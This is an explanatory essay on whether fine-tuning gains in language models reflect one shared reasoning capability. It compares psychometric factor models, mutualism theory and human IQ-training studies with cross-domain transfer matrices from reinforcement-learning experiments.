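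The drugs worked better on six items, including depressed mood, guilt and loss of interest in work, that psychiatrists had already singled out as a purer measure of severity. The reduction was about 0.38 on those six and 0.11 on the other eleven. The difference between the two groups of items accounted for about half of the variation in effects.

This variation is weaker evidence against a single severity trait than it looks. The statistical model that Gilbert and colleagues used gives every item the same loading. If the six core items have higher loadings than the others, the proportional-change test predicts larger effects on them. Side effects are harder to reconcile with a single trait. SSRIs can disturb sleep, reduce appetite and cause sexual problems, and the scale has items for all of these. Two other antidepressants, amitriptyline and mirtazapine, make patients sleepy and hungry,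 so a scale with many sleep and appetite items might make them look more effective than they are.

A benchmark has the same structure, with its questions as the items. Fine-tuning may improve reasoning and also change something that matters only for certain questions, such as how carefully the model copies numbers. With results for each question, rather than only the total, researchers can check whether gains are larger on the questions with higher loadings. Gilbert and colleagues warn that picking the items most sensitive to a treatment makes the measured effect larger without making the treatment better. They cite a review of 15 education trials, in one of which a single test item produced 40% of the effect.

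### What the rival explanations predict

If a test contradicts the single-capability explanation, something other than a single capability is involved. A result that fits the explanation is informative only if the rival explanations predicted a different one. The main rival explanations make different predictions for three kinds of experiment.

| Explanation | Fine-tuning on one task | Removing a part | Two different interventions |
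|---|---|---|---|
| One shared capability | Untrained tasks gain in proportion to their loadings | If the part serves the capability, all tasks fall in proportion to their loadings | The same pattern, at different sizes |
| Direct effects on single tasks | Only the trained task gains | Only the tasks that use the part fall | Unrelated patterns |
| Several correlated capabilities | Tasks that depend on the trained capability gain; others gain only if the training reaches their capability too | One group of tasks falls, or several if the part serves several capabilities | Different patterns, all mixtures of a few basic ones |
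| A shared answer format | Tasks in that format gain, whatever ability they need | If the part handles the format, all tasks in that format fall | The same pattern, until someone changes the format |
| Skills that support one another | The trained task gains most; others gain according to the help they get from it | Tasks that use the part fall; others suffer only if the model goes on learning | Patterns that depend on which skill changed |

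Direct effects are the easiest to tell apart from a shared capability because they leave most tasks unchanged. They can also alter the correlations that suggested a shared capability. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt imagine a new treatment that affects only two of several indicators and then spreads through the population. Those two indicators now vary together more than the factor can explain, and a one-factor equation that used to fit no longer does. If many developers adopted the same training set for mathematics and code, the correlations on leaderboards might change in this way within a year, even though each model had only gained two specific skills.

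Several correlated capabilities produce a table whose rank is the number of capabilities. With two, every row is a mixture of two basic patterns. The claim remains testable as long as there are more tasks than capabilities, but each added capability makes the claim easier to satisfy. Someone free to add a second capability afterwards could explain gains of 0.40, 0.05 and 0. The correlation between two capabilities is also a poor guide to what training will do. Reasoning and factual knowledge might correlate at 0.7 across AI models because well-funded developers invest in both, but raising one model's reasoning by 0.5 would not necessarily raise its knowledge by 0.35.

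A shared answer format is more troublesome, because it can also produce a table of rank one. Suppose a scoring program counts an answer only if it stands alone on the last line, and a model often puts it elsewhere. Any training that teaches the model to put its answer there will raise its score on every benchmark that uses this program, each by the share of correct answers the program used to miss. Different kinds of training will produce the same pattern of gains. It might even resemble the loadings, since differences in how well models follow the format would have contributed to the correlations. Researchers can test for this explanation by scoring the same answers with a more tolerant program, or by asking for answers in a different form. Gains in reasoning should remain under both changes.

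### Skills that support one another

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) gives a mathematical form to the idea that abilities help each other grow. In children, for example, better short-term memory helps develop better learning strategies, which make memory more efficient. This idea is called mutualism, and its mathematics comes from ecology. In a healthy lake, the water, plants and fish, among other things, are all in good condition, and biologists explain this by how these things affect each other, without assuming a general factor.

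In their equation each skill x_i grows towards a limit K_i of its own, and every other skill x_j adds to its growth through a link of strength M_ij. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + (the sum of M_ij x_j over all the other skills)

Each skill ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the other skills. That help depends on the other skills' final levels, so a high limit on one skill raises all of them a little.

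Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills. They drew each person's limits for the skills independently, so there was no common resource, and set every link between skills to 0.05. The skills correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor equation fitted well, with large loadings for every skill. They then ran a second simulation with no links, but with limits that correlated at 0.5, as they would if a general factor were real. The results were almost identical. In this simple case the two theories imply exactly the same correlations, so no amount of data on final scores could separate them. Two simulated people could also reach the same total in different ways, one through unusually high limits for memory skills and the other through unusually high limits for language skills.

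The theories do predict different results when one skill is changed. If training raises one skill's limit by 1, solving the equation for these 16 skills gives a rise of about 1.14 in the trained skill and about 0.19 in each of the other fifteen. If training instead raised a shared capability with equal loadings, all sixteen would rise equally. Training a second skill gives the same pattern, except that the second skill now rises most, so the full table of changes is far from rank one.

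However, the difference lies entirely in the trained skills. The untrained ones all gain 0.19 whichever skill the researcher trains, and a realist who allows that training also teaches a trick for the trained task would expect the same. So when the links are all equal, a test that leaves out the trained task cannot detect mutualism. Links in a real system are unlikely to be equal. Van der Maas and colleagues also simulated four groups of four skills, with links of 0.08 inside a group and 0.02 between groups. When that case is solved the same way, training one skill raises the other three in its group by about 0.11 and the twelve outside it by about 0.05, so which skills gain most depends on the group of the trained skill. A study that trains several dissimilar tasks has the best chance of detecting this pattern.

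Under mutualism, a skill can have a high loading because it helps many others or because many others help it, as van der Maas and colleagues point out. Training the first kind of skill should improve many tasks, while training the second kind should improve few besides its own. This difference can't arise if a single capability η underlies all the tasks, because the loading alone then determines how much each task gains from a given rise in η.

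The theory describes growth, but a language model's parameters normally stop changing once training ends. If arithmetic helped a model learn programming, then after training, switching off the part that does arithmetic should not damage programming, except in programs that need arithmetic. If both tasks used a shared capability, switching that off would damage both. Similarly, brief fine-tuning on one skill might leave the others unchanged until the model trains on them again, when it would learn them faster. An experiment that tests transfer immediately after fine-tuning could miss this effect.

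*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* also discusses an older rival, sampling theory, which holds that each test draws on many small, independent processes and that tests correlate because they share some of them. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas sampling theory predicts general ones. This objection is of limited use for language models, because a narrow failure after an ablation might just mean that the researcher removed something that only one task uses, which every explanation in the table allows.

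Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, report growing evidence that favours mutualism over a general factor in people. Van der Maas is the main originator of mutualism, so they are arguing for the theory as well as reviewing the evidence. They concede that several network equations and factor equations are mathematically equivalent, and that existing models describe fully developed abilities, although the theory is about development.

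### Accuracy is an awkward scale

The derivation assumes that a score rises in a straight line with η, but accuracy can do that only over a limited range because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions right on one benchmark, 90% on a second and 98% on a third. If training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.72 on all three, which is one unit on the log-odds scale, accuracy rises to 73%, 96% and a little over 99%. The gains are equal in log-odds, but in percentage points they are 23, 6 and 1, which would suggest that the training mostly helped with the first benchmark. Guessing causes a similar problem at low scores, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right on a test with four options.

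The choice of scale can therefore determine whether a table has rank one, just as it determined whether Kearns found one dominant factor or three. Fu and Green recommend summing many questions, because the sum has a more linear relation to the latent quantity than a single yes-or-no answer does. In their simulations, the relation became more linear as the number of questions rose from 5 to 20. Most benchmarks already sum far more than 20 questions. But Fu and Green also want few scores near either end of the range, and a benchmark fails that condition if most models get nearly everything right, however many questions it has.

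Some results do not depend on the scale. If accuracy on logic puzzles stays at 60% while mathematics improves greatly, no rescaling that keeps scores in order can turn the unchanged result into a gain or reverse the direction of a change. Unchanged scores and reversals on tasks of middling difficulty are therefore the strongest evidence against a shared capability, and exact ratios between gains are less reliable. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, because if they try enough scales, one may well produce the ratios they want.

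Fine-tuning can also change the relation between ability and score. Fu and Green compare this to measuring one group in miles and the other in kilometres. They propose estimating the loadings separately in the treated and untreated groups and checking that the two sets agree. For AI models, this would mean applying the same training to many different starting models, because copies of a single model would differ too little to estimate loadings from.

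### Loadings between models and changes within one

The loadings in the first test come from comparing many finished AI models, but the experiment changes one of them. The derivation does not guarantee that the same loadings apply to changes within a single model. Psychologists have argued for years about the same question in people.

In 2003, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that a factor such as general intelligence can cause differences between people without being a cause inside any one of them. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that, on the standard mathematical account of causes, a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some part of it, and ultimately in some individual. On this view, anyone who claims that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores must accept that changing a person's intelligence would change that person's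 scores as the factor equation predicts.

In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) replied that this does not follow, because a factor score only describes a person's position relative to other people. If John's score is 1, 84% of the population score below him. We could lower his score to 0 by reducing his intelligence, or by leaving him alone and raising the population's average to his level. Both changes would satisfy the equation, but only the first affects anything inside John.

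Borsboom calls this relative reading unsatisfying and thinks it makes little sense of psychologists' actual research, such as the search for genes for intelligence. His point is that the factor equation alone does not force anyone to accept a cause within the person. Applied to language models, the relative reading implies that when a developer releases a much better model, the standardised η of every older model falls, although their parameters have not changed.

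Predicting the effects of fine-tuning therefore requires a further assumption, that what varies between models also varies within one model, with the same loadings. That assumption could easily be false. Larger models may be better at mathematics, code and logic in the ratio 8 to 6 to 5 because of what developers buy when they have more money, while improving one model's reasoning might raise its scores on all three tasks equally. The first test would then reject a shared capability that the model really has.

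The second test avoids this problem because it takes its pattern from the changes in the model's scores. If fine-tuning on geometry, fine-tuning on deduction and an ablation all change the task scores in the ratio 1 to 1 to 1, they probably changed the same thing in the model, though it may not be the factor in the leaderboard data. Researchers can then use that ratio as within-model loadings to predict the effect of an untried intervention, and test the prediction. They would have to repeat the experiment on other starting models before claiming that the ratio holds for language models in general.

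## Training studies of human intelligence

Psychologists were trying to raise children's intelligence long before anyone fine-tuned a language model, and they also had difficulty telling whether a higher score meant a higher ability. The latent capability here is *g*, the general factor behind the positive correlations between mental tests. An IQ score combines the results of many such tests on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. It can rise because *g* has risen or because people have got better at some of the tests.

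### The Milwaukee Project

Most preschool programmes raise IQ by about five points, and the gain usually disappears within a year or two. The Milwaukee Project, which Rick Heber directed from 1966, produced much larger and longer-lasting gains. He recruited pregnant women with IQs of 75 or below from the poorest part of the city, and divided their babies into a treatment group and a control group. Seventeen treated children and 18 controls stayed to the end. From early infancy until they were six, the treated children spent every weekday at a special centre, at first with one tutor each. When they started school, their average IQ was 119 and the control group's was 87. By age 14, the averages were 101 and 91.

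Arthur Jensen reviewed a book about the project in *Raising IQ without Increasing g?* (1989), and he answers the title's question at length in *The g Factor* (1998). He thinks the children had learned skills very like those in the IQ tests, which raised their scores without making them more intelligent in general. He calls such a gain "hollow" with respect to *g*. The tests for older children contain different material, and the treated children's scores fell most on the parts that least resembled their training. The two groups also did not differ significantly in school achievement at the end of any of the first four grades, and the treated children scored near the tenth percentile on mathematical problem-solving.

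The small groups limit what this result shows. With 17 and 18 children, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about a third of a standard deviation. The gap of 32 IQ points at age six is about two standard deviations. If that gap had been in *g*, and school achievement had three quarters of the IQ test's *g* loading, the treated children would have led at school by about 1.6 standard deviations, which is easy to detect even with groups this small. No lead that large appeared, so most of the early gain was not in *g*. But the ten points that remained at 14 imply a lead of only about 0.5 standard deviations, which a study this small would miss more often than not.

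Jensen believed that *g* is a biological property of the nervous system that training cannot permanently raise, so hollow gains were what he expected.

### What would show that *g* had risen

Jensen says that a rise in *g* must produce far transfer, meaning gains on tasks that look nothing like the training. Gains on similar tasks, called near transfer, are not enough to show that *g* rose, even if those tasks normally have high *g* loadings. He describes training effects as shrinking up a hierarchy of abilities, from clear gains on the trained tests and closely related narrow skills, to almost none in broader abilities, to none detectable in *g*.

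One of his checks is to compare the trained people with untrained people who have the same IQ. If the two groups differ on a wide range of other tests that depend on *g*, the training changed something other than *g*. Another is the method of correlated vectors, in which a researcher correlates the tests' gains with their *g* loadings. The method applies equally to gains between generations, which don't come from a training programme. For example, between 1978 and 1988 the average scores of nine- to eleven-year-olds in Northern Ireland rose by 0.24 IQ points on a verbal test, 1.30 on reasoning, 2.58 on number, 6.18 on spatial relations and 8.88 on perceptual speed. The verbal and reasoning tests have the highest *g* loadings of the five and gained least, which is the opposite of the pattern expected from a rise in *g*.

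A significant positive correlation between tests' loadings and their score changes does not prove that two groups differ in *g*, although Jensen claims it does. Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and their scores change by +0.10, −0.10 and −0.20. The correlation is a perfect 1, but a change in a single ability could not raise one score and lower the other two. The method can also miss a real rise in *g*. If all the tests have similar loadings, they will gain by similar amounts and the correlation will depend mostly on noise. The proportional-change test avoids both problems.

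Training may also change the tests' *g* loadings. Jensen notes that the tests most like the training tend to have lower loadings afterwards, because their scores now partly reflect the training. He therefore takes the loadings from people who had no training.

He knew of only one programme that might have raised *g*, the Abecedarian Project in North Carolina, which began in 1972. The researchers randomly assigned children from poor families to four conditions, including treatment before school only, in primary school only, and in both periods (Campbell and Ramey, 1994, *Effects of Early Intervention on Intellectual and Academic Achievement*). Children in the preschool treatment attended day care for six to eight hours a day from infancy to age five, when they led the control group by 7.5 IQ points. At 15 they led by 4.6.

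This lead was much smaller than Milwaukee's at the same stage, but it extended to other tests. The effect on school achievement was somewhat larger than the effect on IQ. The treated children also scored the equivalent of five IQ points higher on Jean Piaget's conservation tasks, which test, for example, whether a child understands that pouring water into a taller glass does not change the amount. Jensen concluded that *g* had risen, assuming that the teaching materials did not closely resemble Piaget's tasks. Similar gains on three unlike measures are better evidence of this than a 32-point gain on one, although three measures are too few to check proportionality closely.

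### Education and ten tests at age 70

School is the most widespread form of mental training, and there is good evidence that it raises IQ scores. Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas. Researchers compared more than 100,000 men schooled under the old and new systems and estimated that an extra year raised IQ scores by 3.7 points. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined whether gains like this come through *g*.

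The study used the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936, a group of 1,091 people living mostly in and around Edinburgh. Nearly all of them had taken an intelligence test at about 11, when Scotland tested 70,805 children in 1947. At about 70 they took ten tests of reasoning, memory, processing speed and other abilities, including the one they had taken as children. They also reported their years of full-time education, which averaged 10.7.

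Abler children tend to stay at school longer (the correlation was 0.42), so without the childhood test, Ritchie and colleagues could have mistaken the effects of early ability for effects of education. All three of their models therefore let intelligence at 11 affect both education and *g* at 70. The models differed in how education affected the scores.

| Model | What education affects | Misfit (χ²) | AIC |
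|---|---|---|---|
| A | *g* only | 237.40 | 53,515.39 |
| B | *g*, and two tests directly | 224.22 | 53,506.21 |
| C | Seven tests directly, not *g* | 206.32 | 53,496.31 |

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds two points to a model's score for every quantity it estimates, because a more flexible model will always fit a little better. Lower scores are better. Model C estimates six more effects than Model A, which adds 12 points, but its misfit is 31 points lower, so its AIC is 19 points lower overall. Its AIC is also about 10 points lower than Model B's.

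In Model A, an additional standard deviation of education (1.1 years) was associated with a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in *g*. In Model B the rise was 0.14, with small extra effects on story memory (0.08) and on a speed test that involves matching symbols to digits (0.06). In Model C, education had significant effects on seven tests, the largest on story memory (0.15) and the others between 0.06 and 0.12. It had no significant effect on the remaining three tests, all of which require holding a short sequence in mind.

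Each of Ritchie and colleagues' three models would have passed a test of fit on its own. They scored 0.061, 0.060 and 0.061 on the index of misfit that Federiakin used for leaderboards, below the limit of 0.08. If the researchers had fitted only Model A, they could have reported a good fit and a highly significant effect of education on *g*.

Comparing the models tests for proportional change, because under Model A education can raise scores on the ten tests only in proportion to the tests' loadings. Model A is a special case of a model in which education can affect each test by any amount. Ritchie and colleagues also fitted this freer model, by restoring the three effects they had dropped from Model C, and it still did better than Models A and B.

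The comparison shows that education did not act on *g* alone, or on *g* with only two exceptions. It does not show that education had no effect on *g*, because any set of ten effects can be split into an effect through *g* and direct effects on nine of the tests, and the fit will be identical. The best evidence that education had no effect on *g* is that three tests did not improve. If *g* had risen, something would have had to cancel its effect on all three. Under Model A, a test with a loading of 0.6 should have gained about 0.09, and the study could detect effects of 0.06, so it would probably have detected these gains.

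The models ranked in the same order when Ritchie and colleagues left out the extra correlations they had allowed between similar tests. But when they adjusted each test separately for intelligence at 11, Model C fit better than Model B by less than two AIC points. The evidence against an effect through *g* alone is therefore stronger than the evidence against a mixture of effects on *g* and on specific skills.

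Nobody assigned these people to more or less schooling, and a single test at 11 measures early ability imperfectly. If the adjustment missed some early *g*, education would appear to affect *g*. That bias would favour Model A, which makes the evidence against Model A more convincing. Unmeasured specific skills would bias the comparison the other way. For example, children with a good memory for stories might have stayed at school longer and kept that memory into old age. Ritchie and colleagues point out that they could have estimated the change in *g* directly if people had taken the same battery at both ages.

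Jensen had also suggested detecting changes in *g* with measures that schooling should not affect directly, such as reaction time. Ritchie and other colleagues had already examined such measures in the same cohort in 2013, and found that education was associated with higher IQ but not significantly with reaction time. This is consistent with education improving specific skills rather than *g*, but reaction time is only modestly related to *g*, so a small rise in *g* might not have shown up.

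### A rise in *g* that faded

The psychologist John Protzko analysed the Infant Health and Development Program, which provided intensive care and teaching from birth to age three for premature babies with low birth weight. According to *Nature Versus Nurture*, a news article from his university, UC Santa Barbara, the data covered 985 children, who took intelligence tests at three, five and eight. Protzko concluded that the programme had raised *g* itself at three, but the increase was no longer evident by five.

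Gains from other programmes also fade. In *The environment in raising early intelligence* (2015), Protzko combined the results of many experiments to test whether gains last. A university article on the study, *The Fadeout Effect*, calls it the first quantitative analysis to cover nearly every known attempt to improve early intelligence, and reports that the gains diminish after a programme ends. Protzko suggests that intelligence adapts to a more demanding environment and returns to its earlier level when the demands stop.

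If he is right, the fall in IQ from 119 to 101 doesn't support Jensen's interpretation of the Milwaukee study. Jensen took it as a sign that the training's narrow effects were wearing off and the children's true *g* was showing through, but a real rise in *g* can fade too. The children's poor school results in first grade are better evidence for Jensen's interpretation, because the IQ gap was still very large shortly before.

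Fadeout is also evidence about what *g* causes. Children who score high at three tend to score high at five, possibly because intelligence at one age causes intelligence at the next. Protzko argues that the programme counts against this explanation, because it raised intelligence at the earlier age without a lasting effect at the later one. However, the general factor may not be the same at both ages. Jensen notes that tests for very young children measure mostly perception and movement, and that *g* becomes the main component only later. An intervention might therefore raise the general factor of a three-year-old's test but have little effect on the abilities that dominate at five.

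Psychologists have also disagreed about the programme itself. Blair and Wahlsten (2002), in *Why early intervention works*, defended it against Baumeister and Bacharach, whose criticism they considered inconsistent in logic and analysis.

### Kvashchev's experiment

The Yugoslav psychologist Radivoj Kvashchev ran a three-year training study with much older students at two secondary schools in a small Serbian town. Starting in the mid-1970s, teachers at one school gave 149 students exercises in creative problem-solving at least once a week from the age of 15. In one exercise, outlaws tie an explorer to a tree, hang a piece of bread five centimetres from his mouth and promise to free him if he eats it. One answer is to blow on the bread until it swings towards him. At the other school, 147 students had only their normal lessons. Both groups took the same 28 intelligence tests at 15, at 18 when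 the training ended, a few months later, and at 19.

Lazar Stankov reported the results cautiously in 1986, and Stankov and Lee (2020), in *We Can Boost IQ*, argue that he was too cautious. Between the ages of 15 and 19, the trained students' average score per test rose from 17.67 to 24.67, and the control group's rose from 18.48 to 23.19. Without any special training, the controls gained the equivalent of about 17 IQ points from growing older, ordinary schooling and perhaps familiarity with the tests. The trained students gained 2.29 raw points more than the controls.

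The IQ equivalent of those 2.29 points depends on which standard deviation is used. Stankov and Lee get an advantage of 7 IQ points with the standard deviations from the first testing, 14 with those from the last, and 10 with the average of the two, which they prefer. But they divide each group's gain by that group's own standard deviation. The standard deviation fell further in the trained group (from 4.37 to 3.19) than in the control group (from 4.18 to 3.79), so part of the advantage comes from dividing by a smaller number. Dividing both gains by the same number gives about 8 points with the first standard deviations and about 10 with the last. Stankov and Lee acknowledge that scores may have bunched together because the best students were approaching the maximum, which would make the final standard deviation a poor unit.

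The trained students also started 0.81 points behind the controls, so about a third of their extra gain was catching up. Kvashchev chose the classes at random within each school, but all the trained students attended one school and all the controls attended the other. Better teaching at the trained students' school could have produced the same result.

The case for a rise in *g* rests on the breadth of the gains. The trained group gained more on 27 of the 28 tests, most of which had one right answer, although the exercises had rewarded inventing many solutions. These gains were broader than in any of the other studies above. But the advantage ranged from 19.5 IQ points on word classification to −0.3 on arithmetic, and with groups of this size chance would move each figure by only about two points. For a rise in *g* alone to explain this range, arithmetic would need a *g* loading near zero,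 but mathematical tests usually have high loadings.

Stankov and Kuei Chen had also used parts of these data in two 1988 papers to estimate changes in two broad abilities, fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (using acquired knowledge). They chose 11 tests for one paper and 8 different ones for the other. Stankov and Lee calculate that fluid intelligence rose by 27 IQ points and crystallized intelligence by 10 on the first set of tests, and by 5 and 21 points on the second. They average these results and conclude that both abilities rose by about 16 points.

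The average hides a difference between the two papers' gains. This is a serious problem because the students and the training were the same in both, so the gains should have been about the same if both sets of tests measured one fluid ability. Stankov and Lee suspect that the second set depended heavily on visual perception. In that case, at least one of the "fluid" factors was partly something else, and its gain depends on which tests the researchers chose.

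### Why the studies disagree

The timing of the tests may explain some of the disagreement. The children in Protzko's study took their first test when the programme ended, but Ritchie and colleagues tested people more than half a century after most of them had left school. Education might have raised *g* in youth, and that gain might have faded while some specific skills lasted. Ritchie and colleagues accept this possibility and recommend repeating the analysis on people in middle age. The Abecedarian children's lead at 15 shows that gains don't always fade, though.

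The interventions also differed greatly. All-day care in infancy can change a child's health and nutrition as well as teach skills, so it is fat-handed in Eronen's sense. The Abecedarian researchers reduced this problem by giving the control group medical care and food supplements too. An extra year at school teaches particular subjects, so uneven effects are less surprising. What counts as far transfer also depends on the training. A mathematics test is very different from Kvashchev's riddles but similar to an extra year of mathematics lessons, so the same gain would be strong evidence after the riddles and weak evidence after the lessons.

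Ritchie and colleagues had too few tests to separate broad abilities such as verbal memory from *g*, so their models would have shown an effect on verbal memory as separate effects on two tests. Stankov and Lee had 28 tests but averaged them, which gives the same answer whether the training raised one ability or many separate skills. To tell these apart, they would need to fit something like Models A, B and C to the individual tests.

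Researchers could fit the same three statistical models to the gains of many fine-tuned language models, but they would have to decide beforehand which tasks the training may affect directly. If they allow a direct effect on every task but one, the statistical model with a shared capability will fit any pattern of gains.

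## Whether training on one kind of reasoning improves others

To compare many kinds of training at once, researchers can copy a language model, fine-tune each copy on a different kind of task, and test each copy on every kind. The results form a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each kind of training and a column for each kind of test. Each cell holds the gain in accuracy over the original model. The diagonal cells measure improvement on the kind of task the copy was trained on, and the other cells measure transfer.

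In a table with a row for each kind of training and a column for each kind of test, a row shows how widely one kind of training helps. A column shows whether a score rises after any training or only after training of its own kind. The cells must hold test scores, because training rewards are hard to compare. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training language models, makes this point about separate copies of a model trained on mathematics and on code. Their rewards come from different problems and checking programs, and leave different amounts of room for improvement.

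### What one capability predicts for the table

If a single capability η produces the scores on every task, the proportional-change rule gives

gain on B from training on A = λ_B × Δη_A

where λ_B is the loading of task B and Δη_A is the amount by which training on A raises η. As before, the fairer test leaves out the trained tasks, which here means ignoring the diagonal. If training on logic raises the mathematics score twice as much as training on science does, it should also raise the code score twice as much.

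Published tables often show that training on task A improves task B but not the reverse. One such pair proves little, because the gain on A from training on B is λ_A × Δη_B, where λ_A is how much A's score responds to the capability and Δη_B is how much training on B raises the capability. The gain is zero if either number is zero. λ_A may be near zero because A barely depends on the capability, or because its scores are too close to the floor or ceiling to change. Δη_B may be near zero because the training on B was too short or too easy.

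The rest of the table can rule out these explanations. If training on B raises the score on a third task, C, then the training raised the capability. If training on C raises the score on A, then A depends on the capability and its score has room to rise. So if training on B improves C and training on C improves A, but training on B does not improve A, one capability with fixed loadings can't explain the table. In practice, gains are rarely exactly zero, so researchers have to compare ratios of gains.

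### Six kinds of problem

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a transfer matrix, which shows how training in each domain affects performance in the others. They used GURU, their collection of about 92,000 problems covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (such as predicting a program's output) and questions about tables. They trained copies of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from a single domain each, and also trained a copy on all 18,000 problems together. The training was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They tracked every copy's progress on 13 test tasks.

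Mathematics, code and science scores rose readily after training in other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores improved mainly after training in their own domain. The pattern was very similar in the 7B and 32B models. Training in other domains helped less on harder tests. It clearly raised scores on the MATH500 mathematics problems and the HumanEval programming problems, but raised them much less on AIME24 (a mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (programming contests). It made almost no difference on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles that the models almost always failed.

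Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science before the experiment, so training of any kind could bring out what it already knew. They suggest it had seen fewer logic grids and tables, so it had to learn to reason about them from the new problems. This is plausible, but they did not vary how much of each domain a model had seen.

A single capability could produce this pattern if mathematics, code and science had high loadings on it and the other three domains had low ones. But it would be odd to give the name "reasoning" to a capability that matters for science questions and hardly at all for logic puzzles. Floor effects could also explain part of the pattern, because a small rise in ability may not change the score on a test that a model nearly always fails.

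Two features of the design make the matrix harder to use for the proportional-change test. The published chart colours each column from its own lowest score to its own highest, so the colours show which training helped a test most but not whether the gains on different tests were in proportion. For each copy, Cheng, Hao and colleagues also reported the version with the best average score across the test tasks. This favours training runs that look broadly helpful, which makes the weak transfer to logic more convincing.

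### Two sets of mathematics problems

The same study includes a more direct test, in which two copies of the 7B model trained on different mathematics problems. One copy used the full set of about 118,000. The other used a harder set of about 54,000, which left out problems that a weak model almost always solved and problems that a strong model never solved. After 200 steps of training, the best accuracies (in percent) were:

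| Test | Full set | Harder set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

The proportional-change test applies to any two groups of models, so we can use it to compare the two trained copies directly. If the harder problems and the full set differed only in how much they raised a shared capability, one copy would be better at everything. The copy trained on the harder problems was better at all three mathematics tests but worse at HumanEval, and no change of scale can remove that reversal.

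However, the tests are small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so a difference of 5.9 points is less than two problems, although the score averages eight attempts at each. HumanEval has 164 problems, and a gap of 9.2 points is about two standard errors. Two training runs also aren't enough to tell how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated them. The best evidence for the fall is in the training records, where HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps on the harder set and HiTab accuracy after about 150. The table gives the best accuracy during each run, so the final models may well have differed more.

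A realist could say that the harder problems did improve reasoning but also damaged something that code needs, such as the habit of giving the program in the expected form. To explain the HumanEval result, the damage would have to spoil one correct program in nine. The other code test, LiveCodeBench, can't settle whether this happened, because the same rate of damage would lower its score by only about one point, which is too little to detect. But a realist who says this can no longer use the gain in mathematics to predict whether code will improve.

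Comparing finished models gives a similar result. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another team's model, started from the same 32B model as the version trained on all of GURU but was trained mainly on mathematics. It scored higher than the GURU model on AIME24 (47.5% against 34.9%) but much lower on the logic grids of Zebra Puzzle (0.5% against 45.2%). The Zebra Puzzle gap probably isn't entirely due to reasoning. The test gives partial credit, so even guesses should earn more than 0.5% if the grid is filled in properly. Open-Reasoner-Zero may rarely have given its answers in the required form.

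### A complete matrix

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, give the numbers for a whole matrix. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer and smaller model, on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The logic problems are "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The puzzle domain mixes 36 other types of problem. The gains were, in percentage points:

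| Training | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by at least 18 points, but only training on logic raised the logic score by more than 13. Training on logic raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, while training on mathematics raised the logic score by 9.0. On its own, this asymmetry could be explained by a single capability that affects the logic score only weakly.

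The ratios between gains are harder to explain. The copy trained on puzzles had a higher logic score than the copy trained on science (32.9% against 25.9%) but a lower mathematics score (58.4% against 62.6%). If one capability accounted for both scores, the copy whose training raised it more should have scored higher on both tests. The logic test has 700 questions, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a seven-point gap. The mismatch remains when the gains are measured in log-odds. Puzzle training raised the logic score more than twice as much as science training did, so it should have done the same for the mathematics score, but it raised that score slightly less.

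Puzzles and knights-and-knaves problems are similar, so puzzle training may have taught skills that apply directly to the logic test. Mathematics and science are unlike both, so comparing the two copies on those subjects avoids this problem. The copy trained on logic did slightly better at mathematics (60.6% against 58.4%), and the copy trained on puzzles did clearly better at science (29.2% against 21.5%). Which copy did better again depends on the test, but this evidence is weaker. The difference in mathematics could be chance, because the first recorded mathematics scores of the four runs ranged from 36.4% to 41.8% even though all four started from the same model.

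Another problem with the science column is that some of the apparent transfer may be only a greater tendency to finish with a valid answer. The test, GPQA, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing every time would score about 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could use. It scored 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic, both still below the level of guessing.

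### Training in a different order

Yang and colleagues also trained copies on two domains, one after the other. Training on mathematics and then on science gave 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. These scores are not comparable with those in the matrix. A model trained on mathematics alone scored 82.8% in this experiment and 66.3% in the matrix, probably because Yang and colleagues tested the models differently.

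Mathematics training raised the science score of an untrained model by nine points, but it reduced the score from 38.3% to 25.4% when it came after another kind of training. If each kind of training added a fixed amount to one capability, the order would not matter. A model that is already good at reasoning may gain less from more practice, but diminishing returns could only make the second gain smaller and could not cause a loss.

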